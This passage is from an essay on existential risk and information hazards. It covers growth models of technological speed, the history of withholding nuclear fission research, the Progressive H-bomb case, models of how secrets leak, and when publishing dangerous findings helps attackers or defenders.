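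People may also disagree about speed because they care about different periods. Even if speed does not affect the danger of each draw, the risk over the first ten years is 2% at the century pace and 10% at the decade pace. Someone who cares mainly about those ten years would go slowly, while someone who cares about the next thousand years would go fast.

Stopping research altogether removes transition risk but leaves the state risk in place indefinitely. If that background risk is 0.1% a year, stopping now is safer than finishing in a decade only over periods shorter than 110 years. This threshold depends heavily on the background risk. Tabarrok's list of dangers that technology can reduce includes asteroids, supervolcanoes and pandemics, but *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance per year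 of driving humanity extinct. If these were the only background dangers, stopping would be safer over any period shorter than about 87,000 years. The case for speed therefore rests mainly on dangers that people have already created and on natural disasters too small to cause extinction.

Tabarrok argues for continuing research even if the only alternative is natural extinction. He imagines an urn containing only a black ball and its antidote. If people stop drawing, they survive for a finite number of centuries until nature destroys them. If they draw both balls, they have a 50% chance of ruin and a 50% chance of surviving without limit, and a 50% chance of an unlimited future is worth more than any finite one. The same reasoning would favor drawing even if the chance of survival were one in a million, so it works only for people willing to accept almost any gamble for an unlimited future.

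### Models of growth and existential risk

Economists have studied this trade-off in more detail. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. An existential catastrophe here means extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare, which is much worse than what Bostrom calls devastation. If X is the sum of this yearly risk over all future time, the probability that civilization survives indefinitely is exp(−X).

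The amount each level of technology adds to X is its yearly risk multiplied by the time people spend at that level, so passing through it twice as fast halves that amount. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, X is infinite and a catastrophe is certain eventually, so in the long run people lose nothing by speeding up. Freezing technology also makes X infinite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower at first, but people would then have to relive the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

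This simple model gives no reason to expect the future to be safer than the present. A second model therefore adds a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the risk. The yearly risk is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the risk if people consume all they can, but halves it if they hold consumption at its old level and spend the whole gain on safety.

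While society is poor, the planner spends nothing on safety, and the risk rises with technology. As people become richer, an extra unit of consumption matters less to them and the future becomes more valuable. The planner eventually gives up some consumption for safety, and the risk starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries develop. This curve would explain why people might now be in a temporary "time of perils", able to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to pay for much safety.

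In the model, civilization's survival depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. When γ is greater than 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and welfare approaches an upper limit. Civilization has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. Otherwise the planner still spends on safety, but the risk falls too slowly or stops falling.

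Trammell and Aschenbrenner ran a simulation with γ at 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a present risk of about 0.1% a year. In the simulation, the risk peaks after about 25 years, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. A ten-year jump in technology today would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They picked some of the values to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is not a forecast.

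The benefit of speed is small in this example. A 65% chance of survival corresponds to an X of 0.43, and the ten-year jump lowers it by only 0.011. Safety work that reduced the risk in every future year by 3% would lower X slightly more. A participant in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests a similar alternative, spending a larger share of resources on safety while leaving growth unchanged. The participant thinks most people concerned about existential risk are already trying to do this rather than slow growth, and doubts that the argument for speed works if the coming peak in risk is very high.

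The economist Charles Jones modeled the case where stopping is safe. In his 2016 "Russian roulette" model, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe it, each new technology carries some risk of catastrophe, as in the urn without background risk. If γ is greater than 1, the best policy is to develop technology up to a certain level and then stop.

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue developing AI that could increase economic growth but might cause human extinction. The answer depends partly on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When γ is 1, Jones finds that the extra consumption can be worth a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. When γ is 2 or more, the acceptable risk is far lower.

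A simpler calculation helps to explain the difference. Suppose people value a year of life at five times a year's consumption, roughly the American figure that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite. They are offered a gamble that will either permanently multiply their consumption by ten or kill everyone. They should accept a risk of death of up to 32% if γ is 1, but only up to 15% if γ is 2. If γ is 2, even unlimited consumption would justify a risk of only 17%.

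A high γ therefore makes people reluctant to gamble on growth in Jones's models, and willing to spend on safety as they get richer in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. The models lead to different advice mainly because society can stop safely in Jones's. In the abstract of a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that development can also lower risk if any risky technology already exists. They conclude that the least risky growth rate "is typically positive and may easily be high".

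### When speed makes matters worse

Faster progress could be dangerous because people run more experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by making the yearly risk depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. When ζ is 1, as in Jones's models, speed does not directly change the total transition risk. When ζ is greater than 1, running experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after another. The last column of the table above uses ζ = 2.

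A planner would respond to this danger by spending more on safety. Once society is doing so, a brief acceleration increases the total risk only if ζ is greater than 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values in the simulation. This result depends on safety measures that cost the same for many experiments as for one. Monitoring waste water for new diseases is such a measure, but protective equipment is not, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that other plausible models would probably give a less favourable result.

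2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the newer version, quotes a passage saying that the safest growth rate can be finite, though it is above zero whenever there is any state risk. The commentary still concludes that people should outrun risk rather than wait. The passage does not support a rule that faster is always safer, because growth above the safest rate increases risk.

Speed can also do harm when safety improves with time rather than with technology. In a set of slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which policies and other protective measures divide the yearly risk by (1 + t)² after t years, however fast technology advances. If technology grows in proportion to (1 + t)^0.5, X is finite and people may survive, but if they speed up its growth to (1 + t)^1.5, X becomes infinite and catastrophe is certain. Treaties, new institutions and the trust they require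 between rival governments may take a fairly fixed time to develop.

A faster pace also raises the risk if society would otherwise have stopped early. Suppose governments ban further draws from the urn of a thousand balls after twenty years. At ten draws a year, researchers will have made 200 by then, with a transition risk of 2%. At a hundred draws a year, they will have emptied the urn before the ban, with a transition risk of 9.5%. Whether the ban leaves people safer in the long run again depends on the state risk that remains.

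The assumption of a sensible planner is perhaps the hardest to accept. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of early work on the model, includes the objection that even rich states may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest. If so, wealth alone will not reduce the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes a similar point about lack of coordination. It adds that people may underestimate the danger, and fail to act, if the values of a transformative AI become fixed before anyone realises that growth increases the risk of extinction. In the 2020 version of the work, Aschenbrenner had already found that catastrophe might be unavoidable if existential risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish quickly.

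Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of speed, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that current policy is far from optimal. They argue that slowing technology lowers total risk only if policy failure is severe and lasts long enough to outweigh the safety gains from growth. Strict regulation is one of the main ways risk falls in their model, so they do not oppose regulation.

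Their result also applies only when all technologies advance together. They accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging technology for engineering pathogens may lower the risk of a pandemic more than changing the pace of all research. Adding searchers to every field at once might resemble the acceleration in their model, but adding them to a single dangerous field would bring its hazards sooner while wealth, institutions and defences from other fields developed at their old pace.

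## What withholding a discovery has achieved

Scientists who want to slow one dangerous field without slowing other research can withhold their results. How long this delays the field depends on how soon someone else makes the same discovery or one of the scientists reveals it. In 1939, a few physicists tried to keep findings about the nuclear chain reaction from Nazi Germany, and their papers and recollections document the attempt in detail.

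### The attempt of 1939

*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) begins with Szilard's efforts in Britain in the mid-1930s. Szilard patented the chain reaction, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists were unimpressed. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the mechanisms he had in mind at the time, and they suspected he wanted money from the patent.

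In January 1939, news reached New York that uranium nuclei could split. Szilard, who had moved there, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought being cautious meant playing down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would work. On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might later cable a proposal to stop publishing. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot without mentioning secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published evidence that fission releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs.

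The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued for withholding the papers. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority's decision and asked the journal to delay printing. When the French paper appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself.

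On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Halban. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a group in Washington. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

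Only the French still had to agree. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he did not expect everyone to honor an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees of little standing. If others published first, his team might lose funding for nuclear power, which it thought was much closer than a bomb. The team also assumed that copies of the manuscripts would reach Germany and the Soviet Union. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group made the French discovery in February, so the discovery already seemed to be public. Joliot cabled that he favored publishing at once.

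The Columbia group then published too. On 22 April, *Nature* printed a French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. One British physicist decided to warn his government, and three German scientists wrote to their authorities. Official research programmes followed in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. Weart concludes that Szilard's effort came "within an inch of success" and then "failed disastrously".

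Joliot's refusal fits the unilateralist's curse, since one laboratory could release what several others were willing to withhold. Only the French team and Fermi's group were doing this kind of experiment, which took ingenuity, a powerful radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions, but both believed that physicists everywhere were working on the question. The structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed overestimated their competition in much the same way. The secret might therefore have lasted longer than Joliot expected, though probably not for many years, because every nuclear physicist knew about fission and newspapers were already writing about atomic weapons.

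### The American agreement of 1940

In an interview kept by the Nuclear Museum, a physicist on the French side remembered the months before the war as "a kind of collaboration by publication", in which his team and Fermi's built on each other's results. When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but scientists in the United States and the Soviet Union continued. In April 1940, Szilard asked an American government committee to act, but the only answer he got was an admiral's suggestion that the scientists could censor themselves.

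After withholding a paper of his own, which concluded that a nuclear reactor could probably work, Szilard asked Fermi to withhold a measurement. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon was suitable. Fermi lost his temper at the request, but George Pegram, a senior physicist, asked him to keep the result secret. Later that year, German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of.

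Louis Turner at Princeton withheld a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element capable of fission. But in June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published an experiment on the first step of the same process, because they had not connected their work with fission. A voluntary agreement to withhold research can cover only papers whose authors recognise the danger.

Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the Berkeley paper. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was meanwhile asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would release the harmless ones and circulate the rest to a limited number of researchers. The editors agreed, and within weeks American physicists had stopped publishing sensitive work on fission, without government involvement.

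The plan was much like the one that had failed a year earlier, but Breit had several advantages. He wrote on behalf of a committee of the National Research Council, while the German army was defeating France. Physicists in the other countries at war had already stopped publishing, so none of them could undo an American agreement as Joliot had. Breit also controlled publication through a handful of editors instead of relying on every laboratory to withhold its papers. He told authors that he expected to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates, which reduced the harm to their careers. Szilard had even suggested paying young physicists who gave up a publication.

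### Flyorov and the missing papers

The lack of published research was itself a clue that the work had become secret. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, Flyorov was serving as an army lieutenant in 1942 when he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and he wrote to Stalin to recommend that Soviet scientists start work on a bomb.

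Igor Golovin, an associate of the Soviet project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, later made a similar point about the discovery itself. The bookseller Ptak quotes him as saying that the complete lack of an American response to it helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

Flyorov's letter was probably not decisive by itself. According to the archive summary of a letter from Kurchatov to the head of the secret police, both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports prompted Stalin to begin a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. Soviet physicists had also known about the possibility for some time. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had already urged military work on atomic energy, citing recent, mostly foreign research. The papers physicists published before the 1940 agreement therefore showed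 that the idea was promising, and the lack of new ones afterwards suggested that somebody was pursuing it.

### How much time the secrecy bought

Weart thinks that publishing the carbon measurement "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. German scientists had measured carbon themselves but got it wrong, and secrecy mattered because it left them with no published figure to compare with theirs. Publication could have corrected the error, though they would still have had to build a reactor and then a weapon.

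Secrecy that keeps a correction from enemies can also keep it from allies. The French physicists who escaped to England, and the British physicists who followed their lead, also regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. The Americans could not have known in advance whether their silence would mislead their enemies, their allies or both.

After the war, many Manhattan Project scientists opposed secrecy. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Physics Today, 2012) recounts that the founders of what became the Federation of American Scientists argued there was "no secret to be kept". It also describes how nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out in the autumn of 1945 to learn how the bomb worked and publish what they found. They started from an official report and extrapolated as far as their knowledge allowed, and the War Department objected.

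The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States first used one. Bostrom, citing the historian David Holloway, reports that spies in the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet effort, but that it would have succeeded without them within another year or two. If so, better protection against spies would have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six.

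This figure is an estimate of what the spies contributed, so it doesn't measure the effect of secrecy as a whole. Soviet physicists also worked without the papers that their American colleagues withheld from 1940 onwards, and nobody knows how much sooner they would have succeeded if those papers had been published. But the destruction of Hiroshima showed every government that a bomb could work, which censorship could not have hidden.

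The two views are compatible, because they concern different rivals. The United States could delay a capable government that was determined to build a bomb, but could not stop it. A delay of a year or two could be decisive during a war that lasted six years, especially if withholding a result left a rival with a mistaken measurement. The same delay would matter much less to someone who wanted to prevent the Soviet Union from ever having nuclear weapons.

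### The *Progressive* case

The hydrogen bomb's mechanism stayed secret for longer. Bostrom and colleagues write that until the late 1970s only four governments were thought to know it, and that none had chosen to reveal it. In February 1979, Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive* describing how the weapon worked. He maintained that all his information came from unclassified sources.

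The magazine sent a copy of the article to the US Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Officials replied that parts of the article were secret by law and offered to help rewrite them. When the magazine refused, the government sued, and on 9 March federal judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), the government argued that it could classify even public facts if somebody combined them in a way that endangered the country. The magazine replied that any diligent person could find the same material and that other countries already had it or could get it. Judge Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because it takes a large and sophisticated industry. But the article contained concepts he could not find in public sources, and he thought they could help a medium-sized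 country avoid "blind alleys". He gave the example of an oversight in the French team's early chain-reaction equations that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

Warren conceded that other countries might get the bomb eventually, but he thought delaying them could be very important. Wrongly banning the article would damage the freedom of the press, which people could later restore, but wrongly allowing it could help to cause a nuclear war. Because of this "disparity of risk", he decided for the government, although as far as he knew no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way. He first offered the parties mediation by two weapons scientists, two representatives of the media and a lawyer or retired judge, and issued the injunction when they did not settle.

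The Federation of American Scientists, whose founders had said there was no secret to keep, warned the magazine that its article could harm both press freedom and efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The founders had meant a rival superpower with excellent physicists, but the concern in 1979 was countries with fewer experts and less money, which might gain more from a published explanation.

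The injunction did not keep the secret for long. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the secret in a letter to another senator, which one newspaper printed and several more threatened to print. The government then gave up the case. The encyclopedia says the appeal court vacated the injunction, while the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) lists the case as dismissed on 1 October. *The Progressive* published the article in November.

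The lawsuit delayed the article by about eight months, but it also created an attention hazard by encouraging other people to look for the secret and newspapers to print it. The harm done by publication is much harder to judge. Even in 2013, Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say that the decision to publish was wrong.

### How the number of holders affects a secret

If Morland's account is true, nobody who knew the secret had to leak it. In other cases a leak is the main danger, and it becomes more likely as the number of holders grows. Suppose each of k holders independently has the same chance q of leaking in any year, and one leak ends the secret. The chance that they keep it for t years is (1 − q)^(kt), which is the discovery model with holders in place of searchers.

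To test conspiracy theories, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated q from three American scandals. They were PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which public health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each scandal came out.

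| Scandal | People Grimes counted | Years before exposure | Estimated q per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

A group that wanted to keep its risk of exposure under 5% for ten years could have up to 1,257 members under the lowest estimate, but only about 21 under the highest.

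Grimes's original equation was wrong for groups whose size changes. It implied that the total chance of exposure could fall as members died, but an exposed conspiracy cannot become secret again, as *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) pointed out. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the equation. The results for groups of constant size stand, and members' deaths do very little to keep a secret. For a single event that needs no further recruits, the ten-year limit rises only to about 1,328 people.

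The data are a bigger problem than the equation. Grimes counted the whole staff of the National Security Agency, while Robbins thinks the number involved in PRISM could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, the estimate of q rises a hundredfold. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that all three secrets came out and that nobody can count the ones that never did, so the estimate of q could be too high. Grimes acknowledges this possibility but expects his generous head counts to more than offset this bias.

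Hagen also doubts that the three scandals are comparable. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, so they kept the secret mainly from their patients. Hagen cites the philosopher M Dentith, who objects that the people who exposed the scandals had not taken part in them. These people worked in or for the institutions, but the number of employees who could discover a secret may have little to do with the size of the whole staff.

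These objections make Grimes's figures a poor basis for predicting how long any particular secret will last, but the figures can still illustrate how much a secret's duration depends on q. The table applies the lowest and highest estimates, and an invented rate of 1% a year, to the secret laboratory, where fifty people know the dangerous finding. It also covers a team of five and the case in which all three thousand staff know.

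| Holders | Chance of keeping the secret for ten years, lowest estimate of q | Highest estimate | q of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.98% | 98.8% | 61% |
| 50 | 99.8% | 88% | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 88% | under 0.1% | practically zero |

Dividing the work so that only fifty of the three thousand staff see the whole result reduces the risk of exposure from near certainty to 12% if the highest estimate of q is right, and from 12% to 0.2% if the lowest is right. A director who does not know q therefore still has good reason to limit the number of people who see the whole result.

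Leaking a dangerous finding also differs from exposing a scandal. Hagen notes that confessions often fail to prove a conspiracy, because the public does not know whether to believe them. Other scientists can test a technical claim, so they may believe a leaked finding without having to trust its source. A spy needs to tell only one government, and the people keeping the secret may not find out for years. Foreign governments also try harder to recruit people who know valuable secrets, so q probably rises with the importance of the discovery.

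### Leaks and rediscovery together

A secret ends when somebody leaks it or an outsider makes the same discovery. If each of k holders leaks it at a rate of q a year, and outsiders have a combined discovery rate of R a year, the secret lasts at least t years with a probability of about exp(−(qk + R)t), and its average life is 1/(qk + R) years. At the highest estimate of q, the laboratory's fifty holders have a combined leak rate of about 1.2% a year. If the outsiders' rate is 20% a year, the secret lasts 4.7 years on average, and stopping every leak would extend this only to 5 years. At an outsiders' rate of 1%, stopping every leak would extend the average from 45 years to 100.

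Preventing leaks is most useful when few outsiders are looking for the same discovery. In early 1939, two groups were doing the crucial experiment, and an agreement between them could have gained more time than either believed. After 1945, Soviet scientists were working hard on a bomb they knew was possible, so keeping spies out of the American project would have delayed them by only a year or two.

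The formula covers only how long the secret lasts, and expensive materials can delay the danger for much longer. Warren counted five countries with hydrogen bombs 26 years after the first American test, including some that must have worked out the design themselves or obtained it from others. If anyone could have built the weapon from common materials, the newspaper that printed Hansen's letter would have enabled individuals to build one, in addition to informing governments.

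Withholding papers can also raise R, as Flyorov's letter shows. A single missing measurement, like Fermi's for carbon, is hard to notice while other papers on the subject continue to appear. When a whole field disappears from the journals, a foreign specialist can infer that the subject matters and guess who is working on it. Breit's committee released papers it judged harmless, but evidently not enough to hide the gap from Flyorov. Withholding a few results early may therefore attract less attention than silencing a whole field later, but it requires scientists to recognise the danger while most of their colleagues still think it is remote.

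## Whether publishing and discussing hazards helps attackers or defenders

Keeping a discovery from attackers usually also keeps it from people who could build a defence. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge whether publishing helps attackers or defenders more. The method covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories, so a paper that helps attackers more than defenders could still be worth publishing.

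### What publication adds for each side

Publication helps attackers only if they can use the information and would not otherwise have had it. Some attackers would make the discovery themselves or hear of it from one another, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. The most capable attackers can use almost any finding, but they could have made many of the same findings without help. Publication therefore most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a finding but not to discover it.

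The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The last column is the number of attackers multiplied by the chance that each would not have found the information otherwise and by the chance that each can use it.

| Possible attackers | Number | Chance that each finds it anyway | Chance that each can use it | Attackers who gain a usable capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals with little training | 1,000 | 0% | 1% | 10 |
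| Skilled groups | 20 | 10% | 60% | 11 |
| States | 5 | 90% | 95% | 0.5 |

In this example, publication would equip about 21 attackers other than states. Researchers who defend publication often argue that a capable state could do the work anyway, which would be true here but only of states. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about disinformation, arguing that researchers should consider everyone who might misuse a technology, not just the most capable.

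Which attackers benefit from a publication depends on what researchers release. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, publishing it helps even very capable attackers. If somebody releases a program that anyone can run, unskilled people benefit too. A single AI project may produce an insight, computer code and a trained model. The insight is most useful to experts who could not quite have reached it themselves, the code to people with less skill, and the trained model to people who cannot afford to train their own. Researchers can therefore publish some of these and withhold others.

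Defenders also gain little from information they already had or cannot use. For a warning to help, an effective defence has to be possible, somebody has to work on it, and it has to reach the people at risk.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard the argument that another group will soon publish the same thing, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten groups all rely on the argument, all ten publish, even if they could have kept the finding private for years by all staying silent. But a group that withholds its finding while others publish may give up credit for the discovery without keeping it secret, as the Columbia physicists found when Joliot published in 1939.

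### How quickly a defence can spread

The case for disclosure is strongest for software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a flaw themselves, because software has many flaws and they are easier to find than scientific discoveries. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think it is often safer to publish a flaw, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch.

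Physical weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a weakness in the master-key systems of apartment buildings and hotels. He acknowledged that the only simple and fully effective remedy was to give up such systems, which meant changing the locks building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although people in his own field routinely publish flaws.

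For some dangers, the knowledge needed for an attack hardly helps with defence. For example, a design for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker. The balance varies more in biology, where publication may help more than it harms if scientists can develop a treatment for a new disease within a reasonable time. They cannot always do so, and decades of work have failed to produce a vaccine for HIV.

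The next table compares three policies by how long attackers know about a weakness while nobody has a defence. It covers ten years and assumes that attackers can exploit the weakness as soon as they learn of it. If they discover it independently at a rate of h a year and a defence arrives after T years, the expected exposure is T − (1 − exp(−hT))/h years. Under a policy of silence, nobody builds a defence, so T is ten years.

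| Attackers' own discovery rate | Time needed for a defence | Publish at once | Say nothing | Warn defenders privately, then publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 1 month | 1 month | 5.7 years | 6 hours |
| 20% a year | 5 years | 5 years | 5.7 years | 1.8 years |
| 1% a year | 1 month | 1 month | 5.8 months | 18 minutes |
| 1% a year | 5 years | 5 years | 5.8 months | 1.5 months |

Immediate publication is better than silence at either rate when a defence takes a month, but it is by far the worst choice when a defence takes five years and attackers are unlikely to find the weakness. A private warning is best in every row, but only because the table is based on the assumptions that nobody leaks the warning and that defenders work as fast in private as in public.

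The botulinum case casts doubt on the second assumption, because secrecy there also held back defenders. If secrecy doubled the time defenders need from five years to ten, a private warning would leave 5.7 years of exposure at the higher discovery rate, which is worse than publishing at once. At the lower rate, it would leave 5.8 months, which is still much better than publishing at once.

Biologists can sometimes fix a weakness before publicizing it, as programmers do. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, a study in *Science* in October 2025 found a flaw in the software that suppliers use to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and the screening companies sent out fixes before the paper appeared. Microsoft paid IBBIS to hold the study's sensitive data. The researchers tested the flaw only on computers and did not establish that anything they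 had designed would be dangerous. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* recommends this kind of restraint, because proving that a weakness leads to a real biological threat can make the information more hazardous. The fix was quick because the flaw was in software, whereas a weakness in the human immune system can't be fixed with an update.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about AI research, and thought people in that field had borrowed too much from computer security. For example, criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice. That habit is useful and very hard to change. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but someone would have to run it on ordinary calls and deal with its false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing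 would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse. Two master's students replicated the model and published their version to show that the delay was futile. The replication was good evidence that people with their skills could rebuild the model, but publishing it also gave a copy to people who could not have done so.

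### What discussion adds to a public fact

People can increase a danger by discussing it even if they reveal nothing new. Lewis and colleagues give two examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan inferred that they considered such weapons useful and started its own programme. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start its own.

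Before sharing information, people can ask how potent it is (how many people it could affect and how badly) and, if it is potent, how counterfactually rare it is (how few others know it or will soon learn it anyway). The fact that nuclear weapons are possible is potent but widely known, so controlling uranium is more useful than keeping quiet. Information that is both potent and rare deserves much more care. Someone who finds it could show it to a few trusted people first, publish only part of it or withhold it entirely.

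Suppose each public mention of a fact has a 5% chance of reaching a particular attacker. The first mention raises the chance that the attacker has heard of it by 5 percentage points, the twentieth by 1.9 and the hundredth by 0.03. By this measure, repeating a widely known fact does almost no harm.

The calculation assumes that the attacker needs to hear the fact only once. But frequent discussion by experts is an attention hazard, because it suggests which of many public facts to pursue. Later speakers can also explain a fact more clearly, or connect it with another that few people had linked to it. The hundredth mention is therefore more dangerous if it ranks threats or explains why one is particularly serious than if it only repeats the fact.

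The audience matters too. If each of five talks at specialist meetings has a 30% chance of reaching a given defender and a 1% chance of reaching a given attacker, the defender has an 83% chance of hearing about the danger and the attacker has a 5% chance. Five newspaper articles, each with a 10% chance of reaching any given person, would give both a 41% chance. The meetings are clearly the better choice, but with twenty attackers there would still be a 63% chance that at least one of them heard about the danger.

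Withholding information can also lead well-meaning people to cause harm by accident. The Australian government decided that publishing the 2001 mousepox study was safer, largely because another team might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what could happen. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough and prompted work on smallpox drugs. Others thought such information could only endanger people. Another group at the same institution considered the result predictable. If so, the information was less rare, but there was also less reason to do the experiment.

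Lewis and colleagues compare this case with the botulinum toxin. They think a new toxin is more likely to be used for terrorism than to cause a global catastrophe, so the benefits of letting more laboratories study it could outweigh the risk. A vaccine-resistant smallpox virus could threaten civilization, so they think there must be stronger reasons for publishing anything that makes one easier to create. They also advise caution when nobody knows how hazardous a finding is, because underestimating a danger usually does more harm than overestimating it.

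Lewis and colleagues want scientists to make these judgments before an experiment, if they can foresee the hazard. A public argument over whether someone should have released a finding also draws attention to it, and attackers can learn from the argument which methods worry experts most. Scientists who do publish can avoid pointing out possible misuse, write in technical language, or leave out practical know-how. Lewis and colleagues concede that such measures may protect less as biology becomes easier to learn.

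### The bird flu papers

In September 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious between mammals in the laboratory. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team had reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. The US government had funded the work, and in December its biosecurity advisory board recommended against publishing the two papers in full. Because Fouchier had already made the idea public, the board could protect only the data.

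Influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments for sixty days, but the pause lasted about a year. In March the board considered revised versions of the papers and changed its advice. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six, and the journals published both within three months. The board could only advise, but the Dutch government tried to control Fouchier's paper through export laws.

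Opponents of publishing the H5N1 research feared that the details would make it significantly easier for an attacker to create a dangerous strain. Supporters replied that health officials needed to know which genetic changes to look for in wild birds and poultry. By early 2018, the World Health Organization had recorded 860 confirmed human cases of H5N1, including 454 deaths. Publication may help a person who wants to cause a pandemic, but Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as an attacker too, because the virus could evolve without anyone's help and secrecy makes it harder to defend against.

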